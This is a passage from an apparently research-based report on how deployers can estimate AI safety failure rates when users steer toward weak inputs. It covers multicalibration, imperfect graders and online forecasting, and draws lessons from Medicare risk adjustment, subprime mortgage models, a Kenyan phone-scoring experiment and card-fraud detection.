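| Aged 18–24 | 2.23% | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75+ | 86.25% | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

Most of the improvement over the first survey's average came from using a predictor at all. Multicalibration then reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 subgroups, the exception being people aged 75 and over. It worked less well for people aged 18 to 24, where the error of 1.76 points was 79% of the group's true rate. Safety failure rates are often lower than 2%, so an error that looks negligible in a mortality study could be several times the failure rate a safety tester wants to measure.

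A second experiment tested more extreme shifts, using 31,319 online interviews about voting in the 2014 midterm elections and artificial target populations that differed from them more and more. The error of the plain average grew in proportion to the strength of the shift. Propensity scoring stayed nearly unbiased but became erratic, because a few people received very large weights. A multicalibrated predictor that used a linear method to look for errors stayed accurate. One that used decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift, but badly when a linear formula had. The guarantee depends on the family matching the change in the mix, and steering users have no reason to change the mix in a way that matches.

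### Estimating failures with an imperfect grader

The argument so far depends on the test outputs being graded correctly. Many evaluations use another AI model as the grader, and it makes mistakes. The usual correction is to measure the grader's error rates on a sample with known answers and adjust for them. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper et al., 2026) shows that this correction fails when the mix of inputs changes, because the error rates change with it.

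Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm, but catches only 50% of failures in the weak slice and 90% elsewhere. On the test mix, it catches 63% of failures. After the weak slice grows to 30% of traffic, the grader flags 3.06% of outputs. Dividing by the 63% catch rate from the test mix gives an estimated failure rate of about 4.8%, but the true rate is 6.07%.

A multicalibrated grader would give probabilities instead. In every 100 outputs from the weak slice, the grader catches 10 failures and misses another 10. An unflagged output there therefore has a 10 in 90 chance of being a failure, or 11%, compared with about 0.01% elsewhere. Averaging these probabilities gives the right rate for any mix of the two slices.

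In Linder and colleagues' simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. The estimator also substantially reduced bias in two real tasks, estimating employment in different US states and using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues caution that the labelled data should cover the main ways the target populations may differ. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to models that choose the better of two answers. It treats the models' known biases as calibration errors within groups, and reports that correcting these errors reduced the biases and improved the judging on five datasets.

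### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) describes the largest deployment so far, at Meta. The algorithm takes a list of features, such as a user's age and country, instead of a list of slices. It fits a series of small decision trees to the remaining errors, using the current prediction as an extra feature so that the trees can find slices and levels together. It repeats this with the new predictions until the error on separate validation data begins to rise. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original predictor unchanged.

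The team ran A/B tests on 27 models already in use, splitting live traffic between the existing version, which used Platt scaling, and a version that used MCGrad. Platt scaling adjusts every prediction with the same S-shaped curve. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27 models, and the MCGrad versions of those 24 went into production. On another platform, MCGrad reduced overall calibration error, by a standard measure, for 86% of 120 models.

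MCGrad now makes over a million predictions a second, which shows that multicalibration is practical at scale. But the A/B tests compared performance on ordinary live traffic, so these results don't show that it gives correct rates when users change the mix of inputs on purpose. When MCGrad made things worse, the team traced most cases to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations.

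MCGrad also outperformed the original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst calibration error in any slice by 56.1% on average. The original algorithm reduced it by only 1.4% on average and made it worse on four of the datasets. When the test covered only the few slices that the original algorithm was given in advance, its reduction was 36%. The proof that it converges is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles other slices in real data.

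### Calibrating on the cases that a rule selects

A deployer who uses failure predictions to choose between models faces the winner's curse again. Suppose a router sends each request to whichever of two models has the lower predicted failure rate. Half the requests are easy and half are hard. Model A fails on 1% of easy requests and 3% of hard ones, but its predictor gives 2% for both, which is calibrated. Model B fails on 1% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones, and its predictor gives exactly those rates. The router therefore sends easy requests to B and hard ones to A. The predicted failure rate is 1.5%, but the actual rate is 2%, because A receives only hard requests, for which its 2% prediction is too low.

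The fix is to treat "requests that the router sends to A" as a slice and calibrate on it. The check shows an error of one percentage point, and correcting it raises A's prediction for hard requests to 3%. In general, new predictions can change the router's choices, so the slice has to be checked again after each correction.

The same reasoning covers matching problems, in which a rule assigns many requests to several models or human reviewers, perhaps with a limit on how many each can take. Let F(c) be the true failure rate under an assignment rule c, and F̂(c) the predicted one. Suppose the predictions are accurate enough on the selected cases that the two differ by at most α for every rule in some set, and also for the rule ĉ that has the lowest predicted failure rate of all possible assignments. Then for any rule c in the set:

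F(ĉ) ≤ F̂(ĉ) + α ≤ F̂(c) + α ≤ F(c) + 2α

The first and last steps use the calibration, and the middle one holds because ĉ has the lowest predicted rate. Trusting the predictions therefore gives an actual rate at most 2α higher than that of the best rule in the set. Calibration on average does not guarantee this, as the two-model example shows.

Like a router, a user who chooses inputs they know will fail applies a selection rule, and calibrating on the inputs that rule selects would work just as well. But a deployer can run its own router on the test data before release, while it has to guess the users' rule.

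### Slices outside the family

The weak slice in the running example fails 20% of the time. Suppose one prompt in five always causes a failure and the others never do. A prediction of 20% for the whole slice is then perfectly calibrated on it. If users learn which prompts cause failures and these make up an extra 2% of traffic, the average prediction is 0.69%, but the true failure rate is 2.29%. Multicalibration only controls averages over the audited slices, so users can push the failure rate above the prediction by finding a finer slice inside one of them that fails more often.

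The obvious response is to audit a richer family of functions. Ye and Li show that boosting eventually covers every weighted sum of the functions that the algorithm can use for corrections. If those functions are a fixed list of slices, this adds only combinations of those slices. Small decision trees allow much finer distinctions, because sums of many trees can divide the inputs into many pieces. To audit free text, someone must first turn each prompt into features. Ye and Li mention earlier language-model research that grouped prompts by the similarity of their numerical representations, or by labels from another language model. The audit will still miss a jailbreak that looks ordinary on all such features.

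No family helps with inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test. The predictor still produces a number for them, but that number depends on how the fitted trees or formulas happen to extrapolate beyond their data.

### Rare slices

A listed slice can also be too rare to measure. In a test of 10,000 inputs, the weak slice contains about 100 inputs and about 20 failures, so the 95% margin of error on its failure rate is roughly 8 percentage points either way. If the slice grows to 30% of traffic, the estimated overall failure rate of 6.07% has a margin of about 2.4 points. A slice that makes up 0.01% of the test would contain about one input, far too few to estimate what would happen if users moved there.

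Some definitions hide this problem by allowing larger errors in rarer slices. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) divides the tolerance for a slice's squared error by the slice's share of the data. The constant prediction of 0.30% therefore counts as multicalibrated with α = 0.0004, even though it is 19.7 points too low in the weak slice. The same prediction also passes Kim and colleagues' check of that slice with a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, because their definition averages the error over the whole test, which reduces it to 0.197 points. The transfer proof is still valid in both cases, but it requires the error to be small after multiplying by w itself, and a weight of 30 turns 0.197 points into 5.9.

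In Ye and Li's guarantee, the permitted error grows in proportion to the root mean square of the weight. That root mean square is about 3 when a slice goes from 1% to 30% of traffic, and about 30 when a slice goes from 0.01% to 30%. Steering concentrates traffic on a few kinds of input, which is when the guarantee is loosest.

The remedy is to collect more data where it is scarce. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on using an imperfect classifier to estimate how common something is, samples up to 200 items for labelling from each of ten score bands, however few items a band contains. A safety tester could do the same with slices, but only those they already suspect are weak. Grading 2,000 inputs from a weak slice instead of 100 would cut the margin of error on that slice from 8 percentage points to under 2.

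### Changes in the failure probability itself

Multicalibration on the old data doesn't limit the earlier term E[w·(r′ − r)], which appears when failure probabilities change. Suppose a model update raises the failure rate in the weak slice from 20% to 60%. If 30% of traffic falls in that slice, the predictor still estimates an overall failure rate of 6.07%, but the true rate is 18.07%. A new trick that users add to their old prompts could have the same effect. Treating each altered prompt as a new input, as suggested earlier for jailbreaks, doesn't correct the estimate, because the test contained no such inputs.

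Even when inputs keep their probabilities, it matters which assumption an estimate relies on. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* compares two ways to carry an estimate over to new data. One averages calibrated probabilities, which assumes that a given score still means the same chance of a positive case. The other uses a mixture model, which assumes that positive and negative cases each keep the same distribution of scores. Steering breaks the second assumption. In the running example, about two thirds of failures on the test mix have a prediction of 20%, but that share rises to 99% once the weak slice reaches 30% of traffic. A deployer who expects steering should therefore average calibrated probabilities and regularly grade some new outputs to check that the probabilities still hold.

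### When a separate correction is unnecessary

Developers may not need a special algorithm. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a paper on predicting which genetic variants cause disease, cites research suggesting that multicalibration often takes only minimal adjustment after training. This can happen because when an ordinary linear regression includes a variable that marks a slice, its errors in that slice average exactly zero on the training data. The regression is therefore already multiaccurate for that slice on that data. Flexible methods come close to this for the slices their features can express.

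But a more accurate predictor isn't always better calibrated within slices. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had smaller overall errors than a linear model but larger biases in some groups. At Meta, MCGrad roughly halved the overall calibration error of the typical model while improving log loss, a general measure of predictive accuracy, by only 1.4%. A sensible approach is to check the slices on separate data and apply a correction only if the errors are larger than chance would produce.

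### Predicting against an adversary

Everything above uses a fixed test sample. In online multicalibration, inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose each of them. The forecaster sees input x_t, gives a failure probability p_t, and then learns the outcome y_t, which is 1 for a failure. No assumption about the mix of inputs is necessary. For a group function g, which marks the rounds that belong to a slice, the error after T rounds is:

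Σ_v |Σ_{t: p_t = v} g(x_t)·(p_t − y_t)|

The inner sum adds up the errors on rounds with prediction v, and the outer sum runs over all predictions used. The multicalibration error is the largest value of the outer sum across the audited groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that existing algorithms keep this error to about T^(2/3)·√(log|G|), where |G| is the number of groups.

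The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability each time and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds an error of up to 1/m per forecast, or T/m in total. Random variation in the outcomes adds a second error. If the forecaster uses each of the m values about T/m times, the outcomes for each value differ from their expected total by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over all the values. Increasing m reduces the first error and increases the second, and the two balance at about T^(2/3) when m is about T^(1/3). A standard result from game theory shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can do as well.

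The 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this exponent in general. In its hard case, the forecaster can read the true probability from each input. Three groups contain the predictions that are clearly above that probability, clearly below it, and close to it. A forecaster who strays from the truth builds up error in one of the first two groups, and one who stays close builds up random error in the third. Ordinary calibration is slightly easier because the forecaster can arrange for some errors to cancel. The paper proves the same limit for groups that depend only on the input, provided the number of groups grows slowly with T. If the list of such groups is small and fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for every combination of groups, which makes multicalibration harder than calibration by at most a constant factor.

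For safety rates, this guarantee tightens slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of T^(2/3) over T rounds averages T^(−1/3) per round. After a million inputs, that is one percentage point, more than three times the 0.30% failure rate in the running example. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a billion inputs. These are worst-case figures, and the hard case uses probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, where outcomes vary most. Better forecasts might be possible for a model that rarely fails.

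A bigger obstacle is that the forecaster needs feedback after every round on whether the model failed, so somebody has to grade all the traffic correctly and quickly. The guarantee also applies to the run as a whole, not to each moment in it. When users discover a new weak slice, the first forecasts of its failure rate may be far too low, and they improve only as graded failures come in. A deployer using this forecaster would notice users steering toward failures sooner than one who relied on the original test, but only after some attempts had succeeded.

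## Field evidence: insurers, lenders and app users who learned a scoring rule

Predictive models set insurance payments and loan terms long before anyone tested a chatbot for safety. Economists have studied what happened when people with money at stake, including American health insurers and mortgage lenders and smartphone users in Kenya, learned how such models worked. The models predicted medical costs, loan defaults and personal characteristics such as income, so a failure here is a wrong prediction rather than an unsafe answer. Each model fitted past data, but people then had a reason to change the cases it would predict.

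### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can stay in the traditional programme, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a fixed sum for each member, equal to a county base rate multiplied by the member's risk score, which predicts that person's costs relative to the average. If the member's care costs less than the fixed sum, the plan keeps the difference. Plans must accept every applicant in their area on the same terms, but they decide where to advertise, which doctors to include and whether to offer extras such as gym memberships.

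Before 2004 the score depended mainly on demographics such as age and sex, and it explained only 1% to 1.5% of the variation in people's costs. Earlier studies had found that people who switched to private plans had cost 20% to 37% less than similar people who stayed, so the government was overpaying. In 2004 it began to phase in a formula that also uses diagnoses, sorted into 70 disease categories, and the new score explained 11% of the variation. In the terms of the previous section, the government's predictions were now roughly right on average for many more slices.

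In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (2014), Brown, Duggan and colleagues examined how the insurers responded. Their main data came from a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical bills. Private plans did not report their costs, so the researchers compared what people had cost the traditional programme in the year before they switched with the costs of people who stayed. The sample included more than 1,500 switches. For the years before 2004, the researchers calculated the score the new formula would have given each person.

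| Switchers compared with people who stayed | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost | $2,847 lower | No significant change (−$173) |
| Risk score under the new formula | 0.305 lower | Up by 0.106 |
| Cost compared with what the score implies | About the same | Over $1,200 lower |

Switchers' scores rose, which suggests that plans no longer tried as hard to avoid people with diagnoses. But switchers still cost less than people who stayed, by as much as before, so they must have become cheap relative to their scores. Hospital records covering over eight million stays in twelve states show a similar pattern. Private-plan patients' charges were about $1,500 lower before 2004, and the gap narrowed by only $85 afterwards.

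The new formula would have predicted the costs of earlier switchers well on average, so a test on them would have suggested that the reform would end the overpayments caused by selection. The formula mispredicted the costs of new switchers after plans began to profit from people whose costs it overestimated.

### Why sicker patients left more room for selection

Brown and colleagues use an example to explain why a formula with about ten times the explanatory power did not reduce overpayments. In it, three types of people are equally common. A healthy person costs 5, a person with cancer in remission costs 6, and a person having chemotherapy costs 13. If the formula ignores diagnoses, the government pays the overall average, 8, for everyone. If the formula uses them, the government pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5, the average for cancer, for either cancer patient.

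| Type | Cost | Overpayment without diagnoses | Overpayment with diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | −5 | −3.5 |

Suppose a plan spends 1 to attract a healthy person and 2 to attract a patient in remission. Under the old formula, it recruits healthy people and makes a profit of 2. Under the new one, it recruits patients in remission and makes 1.5. Its profit falls, but the government's overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5.

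This result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. The new overpayment is half the gap between the two cancer patients' costs, so the reform loses money if the gap is more than 6. If the patients cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment falls to 2.5 and the reform saves money.

In the real data, costs vary much more among people with high scores. Nobody can cost less than zero, so a plan cannot be overpaid by more than about $3,500 for someone with a score of 0.5. A plan that avoided only the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2 would be overpaid by more than $5,000 on average for the rest. For people with a score of 5, the same approach would yield an average overpayment of more than $9,000. The new formula also didn't reduce the number of people worth attracting. Under both formulas, 77% of people cost less than predicted, because a few very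 expensive patients raise the averages.

Users who look for weak inputs within a slice do much the same thing. Low scores limited Medicare's losses because an overpayment cannot exceed the payment, but a low average failure rate doesn't limit how often these users' inputs fail. A slice with a 0.1% failure rate can still contain prompts that fail every time.

Brown and colleagues are less sure how plans ended up with these members. Insurers had detailed records of their own members' costs, which the government lacked, and they could aim advertising at groups the formula overpaid for. Hispanic people with a history of congestive heart failure, for example, cost about $3,500 less than the new payment for them. The formula also put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs roughly $1,900 less a year to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women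 in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Across the ten largest disease categories, split by sex, people were more likely to switch if the formula overpaid for their group, a pattern that did not exist before 2004.

Some selection may happen without any targeting by private plans. Members in poor health were less satisfied with these plans and more likely to leave them, which would lower the plans' costs.

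### Selection, coding and higher payments

Brown and colleagues used deaths as a stand-in for costs to estimate the overpayment for all plan members, not only recent switchers. Whether someone dies in a year predicts that year's costs better than the risk score does. Plan members were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a year than people in the traditional programme, both before and after the reform. Adjusting for the risk score in use at the time removed about 75% of this gap before the reform, but less than 30% after it.

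That difference amounts to an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year, or just under 4% of the traditional programme's average cost in 2004. The government also raised all payments, partly to replace revenue that insurers expected to lose, which added another $419 to $671. Selection therefore accounts for about a third to two fifths of the total increase of $736 to $988.

These estimates are uncertain. In a separate calculation, overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for people who joined after 2003 and fell by about $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier, a small net increase with a wide margin of error. The drafts also give different totals for overpayments in 2006, $30 billion in *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2011) and $23 billion in *How does Risk-selection Respond to Risk-adjustment?*, another draft from that year.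 The safest conclusion is the published abstract's, that there is no evidence the reform reduced overpayments on balance.

Differences in diagnosis coding, rather than selection, may explain part of the increase. A plan that records "diabetes with complications" where a doctor in the traditional programme would write "diabetes" gets a higher payment for the same patient. Between 2004 and 2006 the average risk score rose by 12% among plan members and 1% in the traditional programme, which could reflect sicker members, fuller coding or both. Coding cannot explain the results for switchers, because their scores came from diagnoses made in the traditional programme before they left. But it may have inflated the $317 estimate, which relies on the official scores of everyone in a plan. If plans recorded more diagnoses, their members would look healthier than their scores predicted even without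 any selection.

Evidence on the following years is mixed. A 2012 study by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse, which Brown and colleagues cite, suggests that selection fell in 2007 and 2008. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, used data on all Medicare members in those two years and found nearly the same level of selection as before.

If selection did decline, it may be because the government was overpaying for everybody. By 2007 the across-the-board increases had raised payments to at least 113% of traditional costs, and a plan that profits from almost everyone has less reason to select among applicants. Private-plan membership grew by 63% between 2006 and 2010.

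### Subprime mortgages

The insurers in the Medicare study had a reason to seek out people whom the formula overpriced. A model can also go wrong because someone stops doing a job that its accuracy depended on. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that this happened to models that predicted defaults on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records.

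Some facts about a borrower are easy to verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Economists call these hard information. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking around, for example that the borrower's job is insecure or that an appraiser overstated the home's value. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to look for soft information, but lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through a process called securitisation. Investors cannot verify soft information, so they pay the same price for any two loans that look alike on paper, and a lender that expects to sell gains little from checking.

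Suppose 100 applicants have identical paperwork and 20 of them would default. A careful lender spots 15 of those 20 and turns them away, so it makes 85 loans, of which 5 default. A model fitted to these loans will learn that such borrowers default 5.9% of the time. If the lender stops checking, it makes all 100 loans and 20% default. The applicants and their paperwork are the same as before, but the model's prediction is now too low by a factor of more than three. (In the banking version of the winner's curse, by contrast, each bank goes on checking applicants just as carefully.)

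How this fits the earlier identity depends on what counts as an input. If an input is only the paperwork, its failure probability has changed from r to r′. If it includes everything the lender could find out, each borrower's risk is unchanged, but the mix of borrowers has shifted towards people whom lenders used to reject. The original loan data could not have included those people, so reweighting it could not have corrected the prediction.

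An earlier draft, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), describes a test of this idea on subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold rose from about 30% to almost 85% in that period. The researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% on average, and applied it to loans from later years, when the average was about 70%. The researchers counted defaults in the first two years of each loan.

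The model predicted too few defaults on the later loans, and the errors grew as securitisation increased. They were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, for loans that were large relative to the home's value, and for loans with little documentation of income or assets. Soft information should matter most in these cases. A model fitted to the earliest loans with little documentation had an average error close to zero on such loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low.

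Interest rates also suggest that lenders stopped using much information beyond credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Those two measures explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Credit scores might also have become more informative, but that would not explain why a default model based on them got worse. Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 636, so anyone who watched only that number would have thought the loans were getting safer.

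The fall in house prices cannot fully explain the model's errors. It made defaults more likely for everyone, and perhaps especially for weaker borrowers, but the model also underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained even when the researchers kept refitting the model to more recent loans and gave it the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster would have known.

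That is good evidence that house prices were not the only cause, but weaker evidence that securitisation explains the rest. The study has no data on how much each lender sold, so it relies on a market-wide trend over a decade in which other things also changed. Default models have also failed in periods when this kind of securitisation barely existed. The best reason to believe the explanation is that the errors were largest for loans with missing paperwork, which a general downturn would not obviously hit hardest.

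Rajan and colleagues go further in the published version, arguing that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. That is closer to deliberate steering, although a lender would only need to know what investors could see, not the details of any default model.

### An experiment with a disclosed rule

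Medicare and the mortgage market changed in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of knowing a rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) isolated it by disclosing a scoring rule to randomly chosen people.

Their setting was digital credit in Kenya, where lenders use phone-use data to decide how much to lend. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Some people manipulate these systems. One fraudster reportedly studied a lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

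In the early weeks, participants either got a flat payment or earned money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts sent, for instance, was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

The researchers turned these responses into costs with a simple model. If a rule pays β for each extra unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units takes effort worth ½cd², a person gains most by choosing

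d = β/c

An ordinary model for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer, and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The estimated values of c were 0.035 for texts and 0.480 for calls. A typical person who knew the rule should therefore send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call.

People at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so after disclosure the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming the rule. Adjusting the rule's constant term would correct for manipulation if everyone changed by the same amount, but it can't correct for these differences. The manipulation-aware model, which the researchers call strategy-robust, uses weights that minimise the error expected after people respond. For income, it cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents,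 stopped using incoming texts, started using evening texts, and kept most of the reward for calls.

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using their phones like a particular kind of person, such as someone with a high income. The researchers randomly varied whether the ordinary or the robust rule set the payment, and whether participants were told the rule. Participants who were told saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the typical gap, across all the characteristics tested, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics.

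| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed: forecast | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed: actual | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead would produce an error 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule's when kept secret. The difference between the two disclosed rules, $0.51, is statistically significant, though the difference for income alone is not. The ordinary rule looked slightly better on data from people with no incentive to change, so a designer relying on a standard test would have picked the wrong rule.

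The forecast ranked the rules correctly but greatly overestimated the harm to the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. A developer who models users' responses might make the same mistake with a safety rate. Such a model could be more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating how often the chosen design will fail.

On average, participants who had an incentive but did not know the rule moved in the rewarded direction for only 38.5% of the behaviours that the rules used, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula. When the ordinary rule stayed secret, its error rose by only about 3%.

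### Doubts about the experiment

Some of the robust rule's advantage may have nothing to do with manipulation. Even when the rules were secret, it did better by $0.07, although that difference could be chance. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that was revised until 2023, suggests that the robust rule may do better in secret because its weights are smaller, which often helps a model on new data. But smaller weights would not explain why the advantage was about seven times larger after disclosure.

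A bigger concern is that, when choosing which characteristics to predict, the researchers favoured ones for which the two rules differed substantially, a criterion that was not in their registered plan (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). They acknowledge in the appendix that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. The 23% figure is therefore probably higher than the loss from disclosing a typical rule. In the earlier version, the average loss was 17% for ordinary rules and only 3% for income and intelligence alone.

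The models also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. A model that relied heavily on a few easily changed behaviours could lose far more.

### Retraining on manipulated data

Companies often deal with manipulation by retraining the model on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with their estimates from Kenya. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then got worse. When the model was predicting intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than not retraining at all.

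The earlier version includes a simulation with invented data that shows how this can happen. One behaviour predicts the outcome well but is easy to fake. The first model relies on it, so people fake it. The retrained model gives it little weight, so people stop faking it. The behaviour then becomes informative again, and the next model relies on it. After a thousand rounds, the rules were still swinging back and forth. One late model had a squared error of 1.67 on its training data and 565 once people responded to it. The robust rule had an error of 9.16 on its training data and 1.94 in use.

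Each retrained model looked good on data only one round old. A developer who patches the jailbreaks found in last month's traffic and then tests on that traffic could be misled in the same way. The comparison is loose, because a new patch need not undo earlier ones and the developer can keep old attacks in the test. In a related simulation, training on the data from all previous rounds dampened the swings, but the model still took several rounds to settle and ended up less accurate than the robust rule.

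Dropping every behaviour that people can easily change is simpler than using the robust rule, but it discards useful information and did worse in the simulations. The robust rule needs estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, but these need not come from a long experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers and a few experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, rules based on them did substantially better than the ordinary rule for one of the two characteristics tested and about the same for the other.

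### Size, speed and incentives

The percentage changes in these studies are not comparable with changes in a safety rate. Selection added an overpayment of about 4% of average cost in Medicare, and disclosure added 23% to the error in Kenya, whereas 2% of traffic from steering users more than doubled the failure rate in the running example. Medical costs and prediction errors were already large before anyone responded, so even a substantial change is a modest percentage. A failure rate of 0.30% could rise more than 300-fold before it reached 100%.

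How quickly people responded depended on what they had to do. App users who knew the rule changed their behaviour within the roughly six days they had for each challenge. The mix of people joining Medicare plans shifted within three years, while the new formula still determined only 30% to 75% of the risk score. The errors in mortgage models built up over several years, and the people running the models were slow to react. The rating agency S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% only in November 2007. Writing a new prompt is closer to sending fewer texts than to redesigning an insurance plan, so users who know a weak spot in an AI model could probably exploit it within days.

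The comparison with AI users is weakest on incentives. Every insurer could make money from overpriced members, and every app user could earn more by gaming the rule. Most people who use an AI model want it to work and gain nothing when it fails, so the share who deliberately choose inputs that make it fail should be much smaller. Card and relief-loan fraud, in which a minority attacks a system that most people use honestly, is a closer match. But a user who wants help with a serious crime may value a single success far more than the few dollars at stake for app users in Kenya, whereas an insurer needs many well-chosen members to profit from selection.

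AI users also learn faster than the Kenyan participants could. Participants who did not know the rule were paid once a week, so they had little chance to work out what it rewarded. Someone trying to jailbreak a model sees the result of each attempt within seconds and can adjust the next one. Keeping the ordinary rule secret protected it well in this experiment, but secrecy would probably protect an AI model much less.

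## Fraud records: how offenders find weak checks and move to them

Payment fraud, like the misuse of AI models, is the work of a small minority. The safeguards fail when a fraudulent payment goes through. Cardholders tend to complain about payments they didn't make, which gives banks evidence of failures that AI developers mostly lack. If the complaint succeeds, the bank reverses the payment, and this chargeback becomes a record of the failure.

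### How a card-fraud detector works

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-layer fraud detector modelled on one in daily use. The first layer checks basics such as the PIN and the balance. Hand-written rules then block requests that look plainly fraudulent, and the remaining payments go ahead. Next, a second set of rules and a statistical model give each payment a fraud score, partly by comparing it with the cardholder's usual spending. Finally, investigators call the cardholders with the most suspicious payments.

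The researchers had data on more than 75 million online payments that European cardholders made between 2013 and 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check only 100 cards a day, though the larger of their two datasets averages about 185,000 payments a day.

The bank's investigators quickly establish whether payments are fraudulent, but only on cards that the detector flagged. For all other payments, the bank waits for cardholders to complain, and after perhaps a month it counts every undisputed payment as genuine. It therefore records any fraud that nobody notices as a genuine payment.

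### Why a test on past data misleads

Accuracy is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time. Researchers often use the AUC instead, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random fraud as more suspicious than a random genuine payment. Even with an AUC of 0.96, an average of 4% of genuine payments rank above each fraud. That is about 7,400 payments a day in the larger dataset, and investigators will never get that far down the list.

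Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also measured what share of flagged payments, and of cards that investigators checked, were fraudulent. The table shows results for four versions of the statistical model on the 2014–15 data, assuming that complaints take a week to arrive.

| What the model learned from | AUC | Flagged payments that were fraudulent | Checked cards that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
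| Last week's payments, with the truth about all of them known at once | 0.96 | 63% | 30% |
| Payments at least a week old | 0.94 | 57% | 25% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 0.87 | 73% | 32% |
| Average of the second and third models | 0.94 | 77% | 37% |

The third model is better at what investigators need, presumably because it has learned to tell frauds from genuine payments that look suspicious, but a bank choosing by AUC would pick the first model and reject the third. The first model is also impossible in practice, because no bank immediately knows the truth about every payment. Many earlier studies assumed that banks do, and the first two rows suggest that this assumption makes a model look about 6 percentage points more precise than it would be. In the 2013 data, the gap was 8 points.

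A test on past data can also be too easy. The researchers removed card numbers from the data because a model could otherwise learn to recognise a card that criminals used on several days. That skill would be useless in practice because the bank blocks a card as soon as it confirms a fraud.

Fraud patterns change too, but retraining a model every day helped little without recent information. When labels arrived 15 days late, a model that was never updated found fraud on 23% of the cards checked in 2014–15, and one retrained daily on the delayed labels found it on 24%. In 2013 the figures were 20% and 24%. Combining the delayed labels with investigators' recent verdicts gave 38% in both periods. These figures don't isolate changes in criminals' behaviour, because honest customers also change their habits, for instance at Christmas.

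### When reweighting fails

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for the skew in the investigators' verdicts by weighting each payment by the inverse of its chance of being checked. The share of flagged payments that were fraudulent fell from 73% to 68% in the 2014–15 data and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. (The reweighted model also used a different kind of random forest, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.)

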